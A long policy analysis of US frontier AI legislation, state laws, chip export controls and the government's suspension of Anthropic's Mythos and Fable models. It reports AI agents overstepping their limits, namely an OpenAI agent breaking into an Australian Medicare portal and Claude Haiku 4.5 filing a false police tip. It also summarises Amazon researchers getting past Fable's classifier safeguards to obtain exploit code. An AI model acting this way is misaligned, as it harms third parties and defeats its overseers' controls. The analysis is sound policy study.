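The bill's standard for "good enough" safeguards would be hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. An evaluator would therefore have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to base policy on such estimates. A compliance audit doesn't require one, since it only checks whether a company did what it promised. Both programs support audits, but the bill's adequacy assessments fit the intelligence-explosion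 program much better.

The bill would license evaluators, not developers. A large developer would need a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model. To register, it would have to file information and pay a fee, but it would not have to prove that its model was safe. The bill is therefore milder than the nonproliferation policies that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

The bill's strongest provision is the power to stop a model. If an evaluator concludes that a company is internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. If the danger is too close to allow for notice, the company gets no chance to respond first. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending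 risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight or a model evading control.

The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must set out the evidence in writing and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. An order could stop development and internal use as well as release, and it would normally extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

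The two programs disagree about this power, although less than it first appears. Narayanan told Cotra that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence of danger was compelling. A final order, with written findings and an expiry date, comes closer to that condition than a general ban does. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until a final order followed. If the leading American companies are within two months of one another, one of them could lose most of its lead in a 45-day delay, so a Secretary with a political grudge could do real damage. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would worry more about a Secretary who does nothing, because the bill would prevent any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the same grounds.

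### How soon the federal rules would apply

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment might not arrive until the end of 2028, although Lifland and colleagues expect AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The Commerce Department would have 180 days, until the end of June 2027, to write the rules for licensing evaluators. Even if it licensed one immediately, the largest companies would have another year to hire an evaluator, who could then take six months to produce the first report. The Secretary's emergency power has no such delay, but until evaluators were licensed, the Secretary would have to find out about a dangerous model in some other way.

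The department could also raise the bill's compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors presumably wanted to protect smaller companies as training runs grow. However, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a capable model, so the bill could exclude more dangerous models over time, and only Congress could lower the thresholds.

### Anthropic's draft

The draft that Anthropic circulated sets thresholds of harm similar to those in the FRONTIER Act but makes a model much harder to stop. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. The company could continue until a judge ordered it to stop, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to stop the model first and argue its case afterwards.

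According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not issuing an order. A judge might consider it anyway, but the omission would help the developer's lawyers.

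The draft also differs on evaluators, who would register with the department and could certify themselves without meeting any standards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act also has developers choose and pay their evaluators, so the same incentive remains, but an evaluator who acted on it could lose its licence. The Act weakens this deterrent by protecting licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

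Anthropic had reasons to fear an unchecked executive, as it was already in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company fears rules enforced against it more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Independent court review is a reasonable answer to the fear of an unchecked executive, but it could be combined with a short order that takes effect at once. Hashim also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Those provisions address the intelligence-explosion view's main concerns more directly than anything in the state laws.

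The criticism was awkward for Anthropic, which had published a policy framework in June asking for governments to be able to block dangerous deployments, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A spokesperson said the bill represented that framework. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the bill's language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

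### Preemption of state law

The dispute over state law is about preemption, in which a federal statute overrides state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI before Hochul signed the act. In mid-2026 Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies and politicians who want a single national standard need Congress to legislate.

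Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, blocks a narrower set of laws but has no expiry date. Under it, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports where these relate to catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, enforce consumer and civil rights law against those who use AI, and set rules for their own agencies.

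Hashim expects the bill to override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but the phrase "new substantive obligations" makes it debatable whether the bill would override laws already in force. If he is right, California could lose its rules the day the bill becomes law, up to a year before large developers have to publish a federal framework. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they lie outside the three blocked subjects. They matter because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, although the June draft had one, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*.

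Preemption doesn't fit neatly into either program. Clear national rules can speed adoption, as they did for drones, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want several regulators with some competition between them. People who expect an explosion can accept a single regulator if it is strong and quick, but if it is weak they lose the states as a second line of defence. The problem is sharper under Anthropic's draft, which would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argues that a law overriding state protections should at least create a federal system that can develop over time.

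New York's law could reduce duplicate reporting without preemption. According to Davis Polk, the law's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. A company could then file one report for both governments, and New York could withdraw its approval if the federal rule proved too weak.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

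### The Medicare breach

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much the reporting rules would cover. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a nonpublic government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists this among several breaches that OpenAI has admitted. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

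SB 53 was in force but probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The breach was far below both. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the agent did that, OpenAI had to tell California within 15 days of discovering it.

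New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect. Its 72-hour deadline would have been much shorter, but the final law uses most of California's text, so a similar breach in 2027 might not count in New York either.

The EU's Code is a better fit. It expressly includes cyberattacks, and it gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), refers to harm such as death, property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention cyberattacks. OpenAI could have argued that a breach with minor effects wasn't serious, or that an unreleased model was outside the Act. If those arguments failed, OpenAI had to report the breach within five days of learning what had happened, although the Commission couldn't impose fines until August.

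The FRONTIER Act would have most clearly required a report, because it removes the condition about injury and counts any loss of control over a covered model. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but a company would struggle to argue that the term excludes an agent breaking into a government system that it was never meant to enter. OpenAI would have had to report to the US Commerce Department, and to any state attorney general who had asked to receive such reports, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this had happened. Neither the bill nor the state laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

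### The false police tip

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam.

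None of these rules would clearly have required a report. A small model may well have been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would exclude it from SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Even if the model exceeded that threshold, SB 53 would not treat a false tip that injured nobody as reportable. The FRONTIER Act might, if sending the tip amounted to a loss of control. The EU's Code is more likely to cover the model because its threshold is lower, but a tip that was marked as spam falls far short of serious harm.

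The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a stricter definition would not have solved the whole problem. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have required Anthropic to report anything in the weeks before it noticed the tip. A duty to record what agents do on the open internet and to review those records promptly would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

Both programs have reason to want reports of failures this small. The "normal technology" program emphasizes resilience, which depends on learning from many mild cases before a serious one. People who expect an intelligence explosion want to know early if a company's agents ignore their limits. A separate, confidential channel for minor incidents, with a longer deadline and no fine for an honest late discovery, would serve both programs without treating each incident as a catastrophe.

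## Export controls on AI chips

American laws on frontier developers have little effect on a Chinese company that trains its models in China. The US government has tried to slow such companies by restricting the chips they can buy or rent. People who expect an intelligence explosion generally support these export controls, though for several reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor accept them as ordinary trade policy but doubt that the controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

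### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) explains that compute is physical and comes from a narrow, specialised supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Ideas are much harder than chips to restrict with export controls. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which performed roughly as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1's release.

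Large training runs also need too many chips to buy unnoticed. An Nvidia H200 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at 40% of its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H200s for 100 days. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

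The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first broad controls in October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later and ended those sales.

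CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the 2022 rule underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips and relied too much on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or let the customer change after the sale. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well past the 14- to 16-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that Chinese factories did this with older machines by printing each layer of the chip in several passes, a method that ruins more chips. Huawei also had time to stockpile the memory its AI chips need, because the press reported the planned restrictions on that memory six months before they took effect.

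In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing worldwide. Eighteen countries could buy chips freely, China and other countries under an American arms embargo were effectively barred from buying them, and all other countries faced caps and security conditions. Large American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including its controls on model weights.

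Trump also reopened part of the Chinese market. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, he said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review each application for the H200 and similar chips instead of presuming they will refuse it. The seller must show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as have been shipped to customers in the United States. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to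 China after Huang's exit* (2026).

China limited the trade too. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under Chinese import licences. Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American policy still allows such sales, but Nvidia has no current plans to make any.

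### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this the "path of least resistance" around the physical controls. BIS guidance required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch, but a data centre in Malaysia with a different owner could buy the chips and rent them to the same company.

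A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

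Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk future export restrictions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule. The firm thinks Chinese labs may respond by training models at home and running them for customers abroad.

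The rule works by controlling the chips because many people doubt that BIS has the power to control a rental itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give it that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Without the Act, a cloud company determined to keep its Chinese customers could challenge the rule in court.

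Congress may soon further restrict chip sales to China. In early December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). BIS currently presumes it will refuse such sales, but an administration can change that presumption without Congress, as Trump's did for the H200.

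### Finding smuggled chips

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, more power than a large nuclear reactor produces, have reached China. The Chip Security Act, which may also be added to the defence bill, would make diversion easier to detect by requiring sellers to use a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department would choose among methods such as inspections, statements from the company that holds the chips, and location signals from the chips.

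A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so a chip there could not reply in less than 30 milliseconds (9,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second). A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. It does not show who is using the chip, so the rules on remote access would still be necessary.

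In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account.

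The bill's wording may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes that the version a House committee passed in March provides only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the inspection date can move chips back for the day. Nuclear inspectors add short-notice visits to their scheduled ones to prevent similar evasion. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the first requirement, a long time for anyone who expects automated AI research in 2027.

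### Three reasons to control chips

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that shaped the early debate, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay well ahead of China. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage to whoever built it first. He also thought chips were only part of the problem, because China could most easily stay competitive by stealing algorithmic secrets. BIS's reasons are close to his. In its January rule, it cited a need to maintain American "technological superiority", and when BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it described the restricted products as "super intelligence" chips.

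Controls can also buy time for safety, as OpenBrain's lead does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that a lead of two years instead of two months could make all the difference to safety. But export controls slow only foreign competitors, and the top American companies are so closely matched that none could safely use the time unless the others also slowed down. For this purpose, controls on China need to be combined with some form of pacing in the United States.

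The last reason for export controls is that they could help build the chip registry that an international agreement to limit AI would need. Inspectors would have to know roughly where the large clusters are to verify a limit on training, and they could later use the location checks and sales records that catch smugglers. The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement with China includes chip registration.

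Keeping the American lead and tracking chips for a future treaty can conflict. A ban on Blackwell sales helps the United States keep its lead, but it encourages Chinese companies to buy smuggled chips or Huawei's, which would not appear in American records. Licensed H200 sales leave a record of the buyer and remote users. Anyone who mainly wants a treaty has some reason to prefer monitored sales to a ban, although each chip sold reduces the American lead.

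### How far the controls have held China back

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the centre has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. A training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger about 14 months (1/0.07 ≈ 14.3). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

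This comparison is good evidence that Chinese developers lack chips, and the controls on manufacturing equipment are probably part of the reason. The size of their effect is harder to establish because Chinese chipmakers were already behind before 2022. The comparison also covers only two sites and leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough for some important work. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users is easier to divide among many weaker chips than training a model is, so this does not show that Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's in training. Serving users on Ascend chips could still help DeepSeek's research by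 freeing Nvidia chips for other work.

### "A modest intervention"

In a May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call export controls a "modest intervention", because countries routinely restrict sales of sensitive goods. They say reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. Their position is less permissive than the one Thompson had said he could understand, which was to treat AI as a normal technology and let Nvidia export powerful chips to China.

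They call a measure "extraordinary" only if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure that does more of these things needs a stronger justification. By this test, chip controls are not entirely ordinary, because they apply before harm occurs and burden Nvidia and its customers as well as anyone who would misuse AI. However, they have a long legal tradition and leave people free to publish research and models.

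The essay's main objection is that chip controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A terrorist group needs few chips to download and use an open-weight model, or to pay for access to a commercial one, and many open-weight models are Chinese. Horinger's figures strengthen this argument. A fourteenfold gap between the largest sites has not produced a gap of years between the models, partly because following a proven method takes far fewer resources than developing one.

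Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. Egan would answer that chips are such a bottleneck. Both positions are partly right, because training a leading model takes a great many chips, but the number needed to match last year's model keeps falling, whereas a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did in 1945.

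### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶/6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. An older estimate, cited by Egan, is that the number of operations needed halves every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The table shows what each rate would mean for a developer trying to match today's model in a 100-day training run.

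| Years from now | Operations needed, at sixfold a year | H200s needed, at sixfold a year | H200s needed, at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 1,300 |

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a sixth each year. After two years, a developer just under the limit could train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. To keep the same capability out of reach, the government would have to lower the limit at the same rate. By the third year, it would be looking for clusters of 130 chips, which a medium-sized company could own. This arithmetic leads fairly directly to the "draconian" enforcement that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025.

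The new rule on remote access has the same weakness. A Chinese company that rented 760 H200s, just under the threshold, would need more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a company starting two years from now could train an equally capable model on the same number of chips in about three and a half months. BIS can lower the threshold, but many more ordinary cloud customers would then need licences.

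These figures assume that the developer learns the better methods. If leading companies keep their discoveries secret, costs fall more slowly for everyone else, and security against theft becomes as important as control of chips. But Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one discovery that makes training much cheaper could break a policy that depends on a single chokepoint.

### Why a lead in compute can still matter

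More efficient algorithms let a developer with limited compute build more capable models, but they do not eliminate the lead of a developer with more compute. If two companies use the same improved algorithm and one has 14 times as much compute, that company can still train a larger model. Rhodium Group makes this point about DeepSeek, whose methods American developers could adopt without cutting their spending on chips. If Horinger's compute stayed the same and its algorithms improved sixfold a year, Horinger would need about 18 months to match what Colossus 2 can do now, and Colossus 2 would have the same improvements by then.

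Companies also need compute for experiments and for running copies of a finished model. Both uses would matter more once AI did the research, because a company with more chips could run more copies and test more of their ideas. Kaplan of Anthropic says algorithms have driven most of the recent progress but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The value of controls therefore depends on the danger a government has in mind. They offer little protection against a criminal who needs only last year's model. They are more useful against a rival state trying to reach superintelligence first, especially if a shortage of compute still limits experiments. At the pace *AI 2027* describes, even a few months could then matter. Kapoor and Narayanan would use any time gained to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids before the same capabilities reach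 everyone.

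## Restricting access to Claude Mythos and to open-weight models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public to give defenders time to prepare. The value of such a restriction depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. If attackers gain more at first, a delay helps, provided that defenders use the time. The balance matters even more for open-weight models, because nobody can restrict access to the weights once a developer has published them.

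### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the cases Anthropic described, the model mostly worked without human guidance and often also produced a working attack.

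Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. The project, called Glasswing, aimed to repair widely used software before attackers had an equally good tool, because a single fix to a browser, for example, protects everyone who installs the update.

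The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives some evidence to the contrary. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That result compares two Anthropic models, so it doesn't show whether Mythos is better than competitors' models. Britain's AI Security Institute provides better evidence on that question, reporting that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

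### The Pentagon, the White House and Mythos

The US government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Mythos appeared. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Capacity explains that this label, which the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, effectively bars defence contractors from using Claude in military work.

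Courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

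Officials sought access to Mythos even though the government had designated Anthropic a security risk. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks in mid-April about using it inside the government. Two weeks later, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These efforts weaken the government's case for the designation.

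The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. Officials had security concerns and thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that compute was "not a constraint". On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government, the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group mostly lacked.

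### The order against Claude Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. The main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them with a trick would still not reach anything dangerous.

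Three days later, on a Friday evening, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Three of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

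If those tests are right, the technique added almost no risk, since an attacker could have used a model already available. The tests are Anthropic's own, although the company says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Fable's safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Officials may have feared that one way past the safeguards would lead to others. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a "universal jailbreak" one day, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. But the order gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so nobody outside the government could assess it.

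The shutdown also hurt defenders. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that more than 50 security leaders wrote that it would limit their industry's ability to fix flaws while other AI tools were making attacks easier. Automated work stopped halfway through, and some companies switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Ofonagoro's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reported that export-control experts questioned whether the government had legal authority for the order.

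The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option to reimpose the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

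Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The company did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted a statute that set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act was introduced three weeks after Fable's return, and final orders under it would come closer to such a process.

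Access has widened since then, mostly through vetting. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which security teams can apply for models with fewer blocks. Mythos 5.2, the current version as of November, is still available only to vetted organisations, but the public can use the same model with safeguards under the name Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), down from $25 for Mythos Preview.

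The same page shows how quickly a restricted model loses its lead. On a test of rediscovering known flaws, Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary product line, scored 81.3% without its safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. So Anthropic now relies on safeguards to contain abilities that it once contained by withholding the model, and those safeguards work only while the model runs on Anthropic's servers.

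### Thompson's case for extraordinary measures

A month before the Fable order, Thompson (2026) argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy so far, noting that growth was average, American unemployment was under 5%, and employment and pay were rising even for radiologists.

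His doubts were about danger. He accepted that contests between attack and defence are normal, as with locks and lockpicks, and usually settle into a new balance. But he thought that AI that writes its own code, unlike a car, might develop abilities nobody had planned. He noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal. If so, he thought, governments have to make "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Mythos illustrates his point about unplanned abilities, because Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general ability to write and reason about code. Training a model to program better may therefore also make it better at hacking.

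Narayanan and Kapoor replied later in May through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that their argument about slow diffusion does not apply to misuse, because an attacker has no workplace to reorganise. Their confidence about misuse depends instead on the offense-defense balance and on how much resilience society builds. This makes the safety half of their view more conditional than the economic half, since history gives some evidence of how slowly offices change but doesn't guarantee that hospitals will repair their software.

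They also objected that Thompson never said which measures he had in mind. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it is precautionary, whether it burdens people who did not cause the harm, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. Precaution counts for more if a less restrictive alternative would also work. The voluntary review that President Trump set up in June ranks low on this scale. It lets a company show a new model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. In May, when such an order was still a rumour, Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that early testing could give defenders time.

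The Fable order has all three features. The government acted in response to a demonstration, not an attack, shut out customers who had done nothing wrong, and used a directive that took effect at once. A less restrictive measure was also available, since a new classifier eventually resolved the issue.

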